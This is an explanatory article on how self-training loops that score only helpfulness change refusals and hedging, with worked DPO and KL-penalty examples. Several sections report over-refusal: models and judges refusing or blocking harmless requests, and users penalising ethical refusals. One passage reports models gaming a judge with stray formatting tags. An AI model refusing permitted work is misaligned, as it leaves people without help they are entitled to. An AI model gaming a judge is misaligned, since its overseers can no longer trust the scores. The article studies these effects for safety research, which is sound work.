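# What happens to refusals and caution when self-training rubrics reward only helpfulness

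## What is a self-training loop that rewards only helpfulness?

A self-training loop trains a language model on its own output. The model answers a set of requests, a judge model (often the same model) scores the answers against a rubric, or written list of criteria, and the developers train the model on the scored answers. They then repeat the cycle. A helpfulness-only rubric scores only how well an answer serves the user and gives no credit for avoiding harm.

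Chat models also learn to decline some requests and to add warnings or admissions of doubt to other answers. A self-training loop that rewards only helpfulness repeatedly trains the model on scores that don't directly measure this behaviour.

### Examples, preferences and judges

Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning turns it into a chat model. People write requests and good answers to them, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. If some of the examples are refusals, the model learns to refuse in similar cases.

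Good examples are expensive, and most people can say which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an excellent one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback builds on such comparisons. Raters compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict the raters' choices as a single score, and the chat model then learns by trial and error to write answers that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version, the reference model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the goal as

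maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y an answer, r the score, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. E stands for the average over many requests and answers, and the KL term measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. When β is small, the model can move away from the reference model with little penalty. If the score ignores some behaviour, only the KL penalty keeps training from changing it.

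Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It takes pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the chat model directly. The quantity that matters is a margin, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out as

margin = β · [ (log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) − (log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)) ]

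Training widens this margin, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the reference model. The effect weakens as the margin grows. The formula ignores the gap between the two answers' scores, so an answer that lost by a third of a point is treated the same as one that lost by four. A small but consistent difference in scoring can therefore determine which kind of answer a model learns to give.

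Human raters are slow, and a language model can take over their job. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model gives feedback on answers based on written principles, and developers use that feedback to train a reward model that then stays fixed. Those principles included harmlessness, so AI feedback doesn't inherently leave out safety. But a human rater may mark down a dangerous answer without being told to, while a model judge relies on the written criteria and whatever habits it learned in training.

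In *RubricArmor* (2026), the judge marks each rubric criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the fraction passed, so passing four out of five gives 0.8. Shan and Shao's general version gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. A criterion missing from the rubric has, in effect, a weight of zero. Developers like rubrics because they extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, to open-ended requests. However, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

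### One loop, step by step

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known loop of this type in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a fixed reward model limits how good the chat model can become, so they had the chat model judge its own answers. Its judging can then improve along with its answers.

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model with 70 billion parameters and no chat training. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written requests and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each of these examples contains a request, an answer, the rubric, and a short justification that ends in a score. A fine-tuned model wrote the justifications, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as Open Assistant's human raters did. The judge therefore learns from human preferences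 at the start, although no person scores anything in the later training rounds. The researchers called the resulting model M1.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests, imitating eight sample requests at a time.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5 against the rubric. Because its scores vary from one reading to the next, it grades each answer three times and takes the average.
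4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the pair is thrown away.
5. DPO on these pairs, with β at 0.1, produces the next model, which takes over both the answering and the judging.

M1's scores yielded 3,964 pairs, which trained M2. M2's scores yielded 6,942 pairs, which trained M3, the final model. The published results come from only two rounds of training on self-assigned scores.

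Two side experiments by Yuan and colleagues help to explain how the loop works. In the first, they fine-tuned on top-scoring answers alone, adding 11,254 that had received a perfect 5. This brought no improvement, as the resulting model won 29% of comparisons and the baseline won 30%. A loop like this needs the rejected answers too, because it teaches a model partly by showing it what to stop writing. In the second experiment, they left out the judging examples. The scores then bunched at 4, and the first round produced only 541 usable pairs.

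The full version raised scores, as its designers hoped. When GPT-4 compared answers to 256 test requests, M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of cases and lost in 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test of how well models follow instructions, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 20.44% for M3. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 requests also favoured the later models. The average answer more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues concede may account for some of the gain, since judges tend to favour longer answers. None of these tests counted refusals or harmful answers.

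One detail of the procedure matters for everything that comes after a first round. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse such loops mathematically and take the current model as the reference model in each new round. The penalty then measures distance from the previous round, and not from the model that the developers started with. (The reward in their analysis is the model's own probability for an answer; there is no rubric in it.)

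### The five points

Yuan and colleagues use an additive rubric, in which the judge starts from zero and adds a point for each of five levels the answer reaches. They summarise the levels as relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. An answer earns the first point if it is relevant and offers some information, even if it is incomplete. It earns the second if it deals with a substantial part of the question, and the third if it covers the basics in a useful way. For the fourth, it must read as if an AI assistant wrote it and be direct, comprehensive and well organised. For the fifth, it must fit the question closely, show expert knowledge, hold the reader's interest and contain nothing superfluous.

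The rubric gives no points for declining a dangerous request, including a warning, or admitting uncertainty, and it deducts none for harmful content. As worded, it could give all five points to thorough, expert instructions for making a poison. Yuan and colleagues described their aim as answers that are "helpful (and harmless)", but the criteria don't include harmlessness.

Yuan and colleagues had also tried an older rubric that sorted answers into five grades. Its lowest grade covered answers that were "controversial", the closest either rubric comes to mentioning harm, and answers that were not exactly what the user had asked for. They dropped it because the model judged answers poorly with it, a sensible reason unrelated to safety. The same lightly trained model agreed with human raters on 26.6% of pairs when it used the grades and 65.1% when it used the additive points.

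The rubric's wording does not fully determine the scores, however. The judge learned from human rankings, and if Open Assistant's raters preferred cautious answers to dangerous requests, the judge may to some extent score such answers as more "useful". The loop also can't change refusals much unless some of the requests provoke them. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's own safety-trained chat version of Llama 2, wrote the new requests, and the researchers filtered them by keyword. Harmful requests were probably rare, though the paper gives no count. A judge may also fail to return a score on such requests. In a preliminary test for *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of model safety in African languages, up to 70% of judgments on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked, even though the models were explicitly told to act as judges.

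Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and listed safety evaluation and safety training within the loop as work still to do. They also hoped that, since the model became a better judge from round to round, its safety might improve too, with later versions catching difficult cases that earlier ones missed.

This hope rests on a narrow result. The model's agreement with human rankings of paired answers rose from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3, but the rankings came from Open Assistant and covered general answers, with no separate test of harmful ones. Yuan and colleagues proposed having the model judge safety specifically, which would require giving it safety criteria. Getting better at applying five helpfulness criteria would not obviously make the model better at judging safety, which none of them covers.

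### Loops in use

Self-scoring against rubrics began as a research idea, but developers now use it to train widely used models. The criteria vary a good deal, and so does how much developers disclose about them.

Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) give one of the clearest accounts of such a loop in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. At Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, they trained the open model Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, each with about eleven detailed scoring criteria. The model graded its own answers one criterion at a time. Its score on the hardest questions, as graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500, compared with 0.446 when a frozen copy of the original model was the judge during training. They used no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Before training, the model graded its own answers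 more leniently than GPT-4.1 did, giving them 0.288 rather than 0.147.

This is a self-training loop, but its rubric rewards more than helpfulness. One of HealthBench's themes is responding under uncertainty, so some forms of caution can earn points. Having a model grade its own work and leaving harm out of the rubric are separate design choices, and it is easy to mistake an effect of one for an effect of the other.

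The Chinese developer DeepSeek used self-judging to train a flagship model, released in April 2026. According to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers dropped the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to check by rule. Instead, the model being trained scores the answers itself, using data built around rubrics, and the developers train it to judge and answer together. The report's description of the method does not list the criteria. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method, in which the model ranks its own answers against several sets of rubrics.

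The model can also write the criteria. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a stronger outside model that researches each request and drafts a rubric for it. In the "bootstrap" version, the model in training does this for its own next round. It then determines whether the rubrics used to train it mention harm.

Helpfulness-only rubrics are harder to document in commercial training. The nearest case in Shan and Shao's survey is GLM-5, another Chinese model, whose developers scored chat and role-playing data on instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. None of these criteria covers harm, but they apply to only one portion of the training data, and a developer can run safety training elsewhere. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) lists safety among the dimensions that a good rubric should cover.

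### Refusal, caution and over-refusal

A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the user asked, such as saying no to a request for working instructions for a nerve agent. Caution is careful behaviour short of refusal. For example, a model may explain how to get mould off a bathroom wall and warn that bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. It may say that a contract clause is unlikely to be enforceable but that this depends on the country. It may admit that it does not know the date of an obscure battle. An agent told to delete old files may first ask whether the backups count.

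These behaviours affect a helpfulness score by very different amounts. The refusal withholds nearly all of the help, while the warning about bleach adds one sentence to an otherwise complete answer, and some judges might count it as useful. There is no reason to expect a loop to change them all in the same way, and measuring one tells us little about the others.

Refusing more often can make a model less helpful without making anyone safer. If a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and gets a polite lecture about violence, the model has declined a harmless request, probably because of the word "kill". This is called over-refusal. A model that refuses too little gives dangerous help to people who intend to use it. *AfriGuard* accounts for both errors by defining a safe response as one that complies with benign requests and refuses or redirects harmful ones. Rubrics can cause either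 error. Shan and Shao describe models that aggressively refuse valid requests, at the expense of helpfulness, because a safety criterion rewards them for it.

A falling refusal rate is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 mixed requests before training and 10 afterwards. The loop has repaired a fault if the 20 requests the model now answers are questions about frozen processes, but it has done serious damage if they are requests for nerve agents. To distinguish these cases, evaluators need to measure refusals separately on harmful and harmless requests.

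Even then, refusals are hard to count. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce false refusals, uses a language model to sort answers into refusals and compliance. Its judge for harmful requests was right on 98.33% of a check set of 120 answers. For harmless requests, the researchers needed a second, stricter judge because they kept finding "pseudo-compliance", answers that appear to comply with the request but don't really do so, and that a simple refusal counter records as help.

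## How does a helpfulness judge score a refusal?

A refusal withholds what the user asked for, so a judge that scores only helpfulness should mark it down. Much of the worry about self-training loops depends on this assumption, which holds better for some judges than for others. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons has no other basis for scoring, but a general chat model given a helpfulness rubric has usually had safety training, which may affect its scores even though the rubric never mentions safety.

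### Reward models with a single aim

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested the assumption in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preference comparisons, which has separate helpfulness and harmlessness parts. A third of the models learned from the helpfulness part, a third from the harmlessness part, and a third from both. The models learned only from the raters' choices, without a written rubric. All three groups used the same six base models, with three random starting points each, so differences between the groups come from the data.

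The researchers then had the models choose the better answer in each of a series of pairs from public test sets, where guessing would score 50%. The right choice was the refusal when the request was harmful, and the helpful answer when the request was harmless but contained alarming words, like the programmer's question about killing a process.

| Requests | Right choice | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
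|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful | refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, harmless but alarming | answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous | refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive | refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Do Not Answer | refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |

Scores this far below 50% show a consistent preference for the wrong answer. On the 100 dangerous requests, the 18 helpful-only models preferred the refusal in only about 4 of 1,800 comparisons. The harmless-only models usually preferred refusals, choosing correctly about 99% of the time on XSTest requests that should be refused but only about 6% of the time on those that should be answered. Training on either aim alone produced models that favored or rejected refusals largely regardless of the request.

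The helpful-only models applied this rule more consistently than they performed the task they had trained on. On new helpfulness comparisons, they agreed with the human raters only 69% to 75% of the time. On four adversarial sets in which the worse answer is often the more appealing one, they chose correctly in only 21% to 41% of cases. They had probably learned to favour anything that looks like a full answer, and a refusal doesn't look like one.

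Training on both aims helped, but the mixed models usually did worse on each kind of request than the models that specialised in it. They usually chose the refusal when a request was offensive, but when it was dangerous they chose the harmful answer more often. Including harmlessness in the training data therefore did not guarantee that a judge would favour refusals where they matter most.

To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova looked at individual neurons, the units that carry information through the network. In each model, they identified the 10% of neurons that were most active on the relevant data. The sets from the helpful-only and harmless-only models overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. When they switched off the shared neurons in the mixed models, accuracy fell by 10 points on safety tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons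 that belonged to only one aim lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most.

They then copied the shared neurons' activity from the single-aim models into the mixed ones. On safety tests, copying from a helpful-only model and copying from a harmless-only model tended to move accuracy in opposite directions. On a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), the score was −0.5 for the shared neurons and 0.375 for random neurons. The researchers conclude that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same neurons.

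That conclusion is less secure than the accuracy figures. On helpfulness tests the agreement score was −0.04, which indicates almost no conflict. Switching off important neurons in the single-aim models also pushed their scores towards zero. If the same happens in the mixed models, accuracy would move towards 50% whether or not the aims conflicted.

The models were also very small by current standards. Three were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the largest was a SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Size seems to matter for the mixed models. The largest preferred the refusal for 69% of dangerous requests, while the smallest SmolLM2 model, with 135 million parameters, did so for 15%. A bigger model may be better able to learn both aims. But size didn't help the helpful-only models. The largest scored 12.8% on harmful XSTest requests and never preferred the refusal for a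 dangerous request.

### What users prefer

Helpfulness data ultimately comes from people, who also dislike refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch separated ethical refusals, where the model cites harm, law or propriety, from technical ones, where it says it lacks some ability or information. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

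Some of this dislike is a reaction to over-refusal. OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks text for harmful content, left 70% of the requests that received an ethical refusal unflagged. Many of these were harmless or ambiguous, such as requests for jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Users were a little more forgiving when the tool did flag the request, and ethical refusals then won 11% of the time instead of 7%. Even when the tool flagged a request as illicit, refusals lost more often than they won, with 34% losses, 15% wins and the rest ties.

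Longer ethical refusals also won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate 9 points higher, perhaps because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives. A judge trained on such votes might learn to prefer detailed refusals to curt ones while still ranking both below compliance.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that Pasch's comparison of votes makes no causal adjustment, although people who receive refusals may differ from other users, and so may their requests. Kireyev instead measured whether users wrote again, using chat logs in which the same model had, partly by chance, refused some requests and answered nearly identical ones. The effect could be measured precisely in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect, and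 one of them had a positive estimate, which Kireyev traced to persistent users who retried the request. A judge trained to treat continued conversation as a sign of helpfulness would usually score refusals lower, but it could also give a high score to a refusal that led a frustrated user to try again.

### Judges with safety training of their own

Most rubric-based loops use a chat model as the judge. In a second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two such models judge the same Chatbot Arena pairs with a standard prompt that asked for the better answer or a tie. The percentages below are wins and losses, and ties make up the rest.

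| Type of answer | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 | 46 / 44 | 50 / 47 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 | 31 / 50 | 27 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 | 27 / 59 | 24 / 66 |

GPT-4o and Llama declared far fewer ties than users did, which raises their win rates for every type of answer, but the win rate for ethical refusals rose much more than the others. After Pasch controlled for length, similarity to the request and the type of the competing answer, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points when users judged, 23 when Llama did and 12 when GPT-4o did. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

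Both kinds of refusal leave the user without an answer, so a judge that scored only helpfulness would have little reason to prefer one to the other. Users penalized ethical refusals more than the other kind, possibly because they felt lectured, while both models penalized them less. Pasch calls this difference a "moderation bias" and suspects that it comes from safety training.

Pasch's data can't confirm why the judges treated technical refusals more harshly than ethical ones. The two kinds of refusal respond to different requests and compete against different answers. When the alternative to a refusal is insulting or dangerous, a judge may mark down that alternative without favoring refusals in general. Tone might also explain the difference. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes work by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that superficial features, particularly apologies, could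 flip model judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. But technical refusals often begin with an apology too, so tone alone would not easily explain their harsher treatment. Both of Pasch's judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence about requests that a model should refuse in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested small Qwen3 chat models as judges on RewardBench, a public benchmark whose safety section draws on the five sets in the first table above. In the simplest version, the judge saw only the request and the two answers, with no rubric. The 4-billion-parameter model chose correctly 84% of the time.

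The section contains 490 pairs in which the refusal is right and 250 in which the answer is right, so a judge that always preferred compliance would score only 34%. To reach 84%, the Qwen3 model must have preferred the refusal in at least 76% of the 490 pairs, even if it judged the other 250 correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only models preferred the refusal in fewer than 20% of cases on each of these sets. The Qwen3 judge had evidently acquired a preference for refusing harmful requests, though its instructions did not include one.

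A written safety rubric raised the judge's accuracy to 95%, so the preference it showed without one was useful but incomplete. That preference also depended on the model. Without a rubric, the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 72% and the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored 48%, slightly worse than guessing. Neither Pasch nor Jayarao and colleagues tested the same judge on the same pairs both with and without an instruction to score only helpfulness, so it is still unclear how much of the preference would remain under that instruction.

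Unwritten preferences also vary between judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that different models often give contrasting safety verdicts on the same input. The models recognise explicit harms such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A loop that relied on a judge's own assessment of danger might therefore keep refusals to requests for weapons but lose refusals to requests about evading financial rules. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) summarises findings by Schwinn and colleagues that model judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on the unfamiliar material that deliberate attacks produce.

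### What the judge's habits would do to a loop

In a loop like that of Yuan and colleagues, the effect on refusals depends on which answers the judge ranks highest and lowest. Suppose the model writes four answers to a request for a poison recipe, two refusals and two recipes. A judge like the helpful-only reward models would almost always rank a recipe highest and a refusal lowest, so training would make refusals less likely. A judge like the larger Qwen3 model would more often do the reverse. The same loop and rubric could therefore weaken or strengthen refusals, depending on the judge.

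If a judge marked down unnecessary refusals but favoured justified ones, a self-training loop could make a model better at both answering safe requests and refusing harmful ones. The figures from Pasch and from Jayarao and colleagues are compatible with this. Most refusals in Chatbot Arena were to requests that the moderation tool did not flag, and both of Pasch's judges marked refusals down on average. On RewardBench's harmful requests, the Qwen3 judge mostly favoured refusals. But these results come from different judges and tests, and none of these judges has been shown to do both.

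In Pasch's data, leaving ties aside, ethical refusals won on average 38% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, 32% when Llama judged, and 14% when users judged. A feedback loop that used either model as the judge on similar requests would still tend to train refusals away, though more weakly and less consistently than user votes would. Pasch worries about the opposite outcome, in which judges reward ethical refusals that users dislike and models learn to refuse more and more, but this would happen only on requests where the judge preferred refusals outright.

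Whether the judge compares answers or scores them separately may also matter. Pasch, like Jayarao and colleagues, showed the judge two answers side by side, so a harmful answer could make the refusal look better. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the judge scores each answer on its own. A refusal may then earn the rubric's point for relevance, but is unlikely to earn those for coverage or expertise. A judge that follows these criteria closely has less room to act on an unwritten preference than one that picks the better answer.

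Some judges may not give a score at all. *AfriGuard* tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily other models had moderated their answers, but in a preliminary test it blocked every request on safety grounds, according to the research database Lantern. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed the same task. If a self-training loop discards unscored answers, the harmful requests drop out of the training data. Refusals of those requests then receive neither reward nor penalty, although training on other requests may still affect them.

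Developers can make a safety evaluation less dependent on one judge's habits by using more than one judge. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) uses judges from two model families to limit "circular bias from shared safety calibration". A model that scores its own answers during self-training has no second judge to correct it. Its unwritten preference for refusals is stored in the same weights that each round of training changes, so a judge that favors refusals in the first round may not do so in the third.

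## How do those scores change the model, round by round?

A judge's scores affect refusals only through training. When training maximises the average score minus β times the distance from a reference model, a short formula gives the optimal result. The formula shows how a moderate gap in scores can remove nearly all refusals within two rounds, and why the result depends so heavily on which reference model the developers use.

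### The odds formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the best solution to that goal as

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dividing these products by Z(x), their sum over all possible answers to request x, makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution balances the average score against the penalty, since shifting probability towards high-scoring answers raises the average score, but each further shift adds more to the penalty than the last.

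Z(x) is the same for every answer to a request, so it cancels out when we compare two answers, a and b:

new odds of a over b = reference odds of a over b × exp( (score of a − score of b) / β )

Odds are one probability divided by another. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the first.

Only the difference between scores matters. If a judge took the same amount off every answer to a dangerous request, the deduction would not change the model. The multiplier is the exponential of the difference in scores divided by β, so halving β squares the multiplier.

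### A harmful request

In this invented example, a model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time and complies otherwise. The judge gives refusals 0.2 and compliant answers 0.8, and β is 0.2. The score difference of 0.6 divided by β is 3, and exp(3) is about 20. One round of training therefore divides the odds of refusal by about 20, from 19 to 1 down to 0.95 to 1, so the model now refuses about 49% of the time.

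The result of the second round depends on which reference model the developers use. If they switch to the newly trained model, the odds of refusal start at 0.95 and fall by another factor of 20, which leaves refusals at about 4.5%. If they keep the original, the second round has the same solution as the first, and refusals stay at 49% however many rounds follow.

The table also includes a second invented example, about hedged answers to an ordinary question.

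| After round | Refusals, reference replaced | Refusals, original kept | Hedges, reference replaced | Hedges, original kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95% | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 46% | 46% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 49% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 49% | 10% | 46% |

The result is sensitive to β. With β at 1, the first round would lower refusals only to 91%. With β at 0.1, it would lower them to 4.5%, the same as two rounds at 0.2 with a replaced reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that several rounds with a replaced reference have the same ideal solution as a single round with the original reference and β divided by the number of rounds. Each replacement therefore weakens the penalty a little more, even though the developers never change β.

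If the judge reversed the two scores, as a judge with safety training might, then by the same formula one round would raise refusals from 95% to 99.7%.

### An ordinary question

In the hedging example, a model adds a qualification to its answer 70% of the time, for instance that a contract clause may be enforceable in some countries. The judge scores the hedged answer 0.6 and the unhedged one 0.8. With β at 0.2, each round divides the odds of hedging by exp(1), or about 2.7. If the newly trained model replaces the reference after each round, hedging falls to about 46%, then 24%, then 10%.

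The gap in scores is only a third as large as in the refusal example, yet three rounds remove most of the hedges. Developers can filter dangerous requests out of the training data so that training puts no direct pressure on refusals, but they can't filter out ordinary, harmless questions like this one, because the loop exists to improve the answers to them. If the judge scores confident answers even slightly higher, every round of training pushes against hedging.

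Users may be better off without some of those hedges. The formula treats useful and useless hedges the same if they lower the answer's score by the same amount.

### Fixed and replaced references in practice

Self-training loops commonly replace the reference model between rounds. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that repeated DPO typically uses the previous round's model as the reference, so any bias that model picked up from faulty preferences becomes part of the next round's starting point, and no penalty corrects it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) describes the same accumulation mathematically. It adds that each round changes the data, because the next answers come from a model that already leans towards what is rewarded.

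Developers replace the reference because the penalty can grow during long training runs until it dominates the score and the model nearly stops learning. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports this problem and addresses it by occasionally resetting the reference to a recent copy of the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced the reference every 400, which makes 26 periods of training. That training rewarded correct answers in the right format, not helpfulness.

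*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) has the best experimental comparison. They gave a small Qwen3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and then ran repeated rounds of DPO, with chosen answers from the latest model and rejected answers from the original. When each round continued from the previous model and used it as the reference, the trait often grew from round to round and in some runs became extreme. The trait mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model, and in the one exception it stopped growing after the second round.

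This is the pattern in the table, but the experiment differs from a helpfulness loop. Roe and colleagues did not study refusals, and instead of having a judge score the answers, they always counted the newer one as better. Restarting discards both the trained weights and the reference, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

Ackermann and colleagues found that replacing the reference model and lowering β, though equivalent in theory, give different results in practice. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to compare the summaries with reference ones. Summaries from a model with 1 billion parameters won 62.2% of the time after training with a fixed reference model and 78.1% with a replaced one, and no value of β closed the gap. They attribute the improvement to replacement steering training towards answers that the reward model scores more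 accurately. This helps if the reward model measures the right thing, but if it measures only helpfulness, more accurate scores do nothing to protect refusals.

Some developers drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent examples, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Ye and colleagues also used no penalty in their medical loop, though a model judged the answers there. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that without a penalty, the ideal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, so in the refusal example the model would always comply. A penalty can protect accuracy as well as safety. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics with another model as the judge, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In similar runs without a penalty, models learned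 to fool the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags.

### When safety stays the same

A reward that ignores safety does not always change it. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the condition from the same ideal solution. For a single request, they consider the different courses an answer could take and assume that each has a fixed chance of earning the reward, g, and a fixed chance of being safe, s. Then

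change in safety = Cov( s, exp(g/β) ) / E[ exp(g/β) ]

The covariance and the average (E) are both taken over the reference model's answers. Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper limit on the size of the change, but the proof in their appendix shows that the two sides are equal. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so it is positive here if safer answers tend to earn more reward and negative if they tend to earn less. If safety and reward are independent, the covariance is zero and training does not change safety.

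The theorem applies to the refusal example with the judge's score in place of g. The exponentiated score is 2.7 for a refusal and 54.6 for a compliant answer. Its covariance with safety is −2.46 and its average is 5.31. Dividing the covariance by the average gives −0.46, so the safety rate falls from 95% to 49%. The odds formula gives the same figure because both follow from the same solution.

Cho and colleagues had in mind rewards that a program can check, such as whether a math answer is correct. Right and wrong solutions are both harmless, so safety barely varies between them and the covariance is close to zero. They also mention rewards that are zero outside the intended task. If every answer to a harmful request scores zero, the scores don't push the model toward any one of them.

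Neither protection applies under a helpfulness rubric. On a harmful request, giving the user what they asked for makes an answer both higher-scoring and more dangerous, so the covariance between safety and reward is negative. A harmful request also falls within the intended task, because any request can be answered more or less helpfully. Safety and reward would be independent only if the judge did not score compliance higher than refusal, or if the model always behaved equally safely on that request. Cho and colleagues observe that safety is hard to separate from the reward when training relies on human preferences or DPO.

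They also give a worst-case limit for requests where independence fails. It depends on how far the trained model's answers have moved from the reference model's, measured by the square root of the χ² divergence. In the refusal example, the limit is about 2.1, but a safety rate cannot change by more than 1, so the limit rules nothing out.

### Requests that never appear in training

The theorem applies to one request at a time, and only to requests in the training data, because the average score and the penalty are calculated only on those requests. Training neither rewards nor penalizes changes in how the model responds to any other request.

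A language model uses the same weights for every request, so an update made for one can alter its answers to many others. A self-training loop can therefore change refusals in two ways. It can change them directly, when the training data includes harmful requests and the judge scores the model's answers to them. It can also change them by generalisation, when training on other requests alters the weights that refusals depend on.

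Preference training can substantially affect a model's performance on tasks that have little to do with the preference data. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), models did markedly worse on tests of common sense and mathematics after DPO training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons.

Cho and colleagues trained on mathematics and measured safety on harmful requests that were not in the training data, so their theorem alone can't explain their safety results. It correctly implies that learning algebra creates no direct pressure against refusals, but experiments are needed to show whether refusals persist after the shared weights change.

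Harmful requests were probably rare in Yuan and colleagues' loop, so any effect on refusals would have come mainly from generalisation. The judge would have scored hedges on ordinary questions directly. Learning to drop those hedges could also make a model more likely to comply in general, but we can't tell from the formula whether it would.

### How real training departs from the ideal

The formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation when the judge's scores stay fixed, though they may change in a loop where the model judges itself. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the formula "an idealized form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning" and approximates its result without any training, by drawing 8,192 answers to each request and reweighting them. Real loops use far fewer answers and different update rules, and some of these differences make refusals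 easier to train away.

DPO matches the formula only if the judge sometimes prefers the lower-scoring answer, at a rate set by the score gap. In the refusal example, a gap of 0.6 corresponds to the compliant answer winning about 65% of comparisons. A loop that always labels the higher-scoring answer as chosen raises that to nearly 100%. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that when one answer always beats another, DPO's ideal solution gives the loser a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The penalty only slows the model's approach to that solution. Training would then pass through the 49% in the example without settling there.

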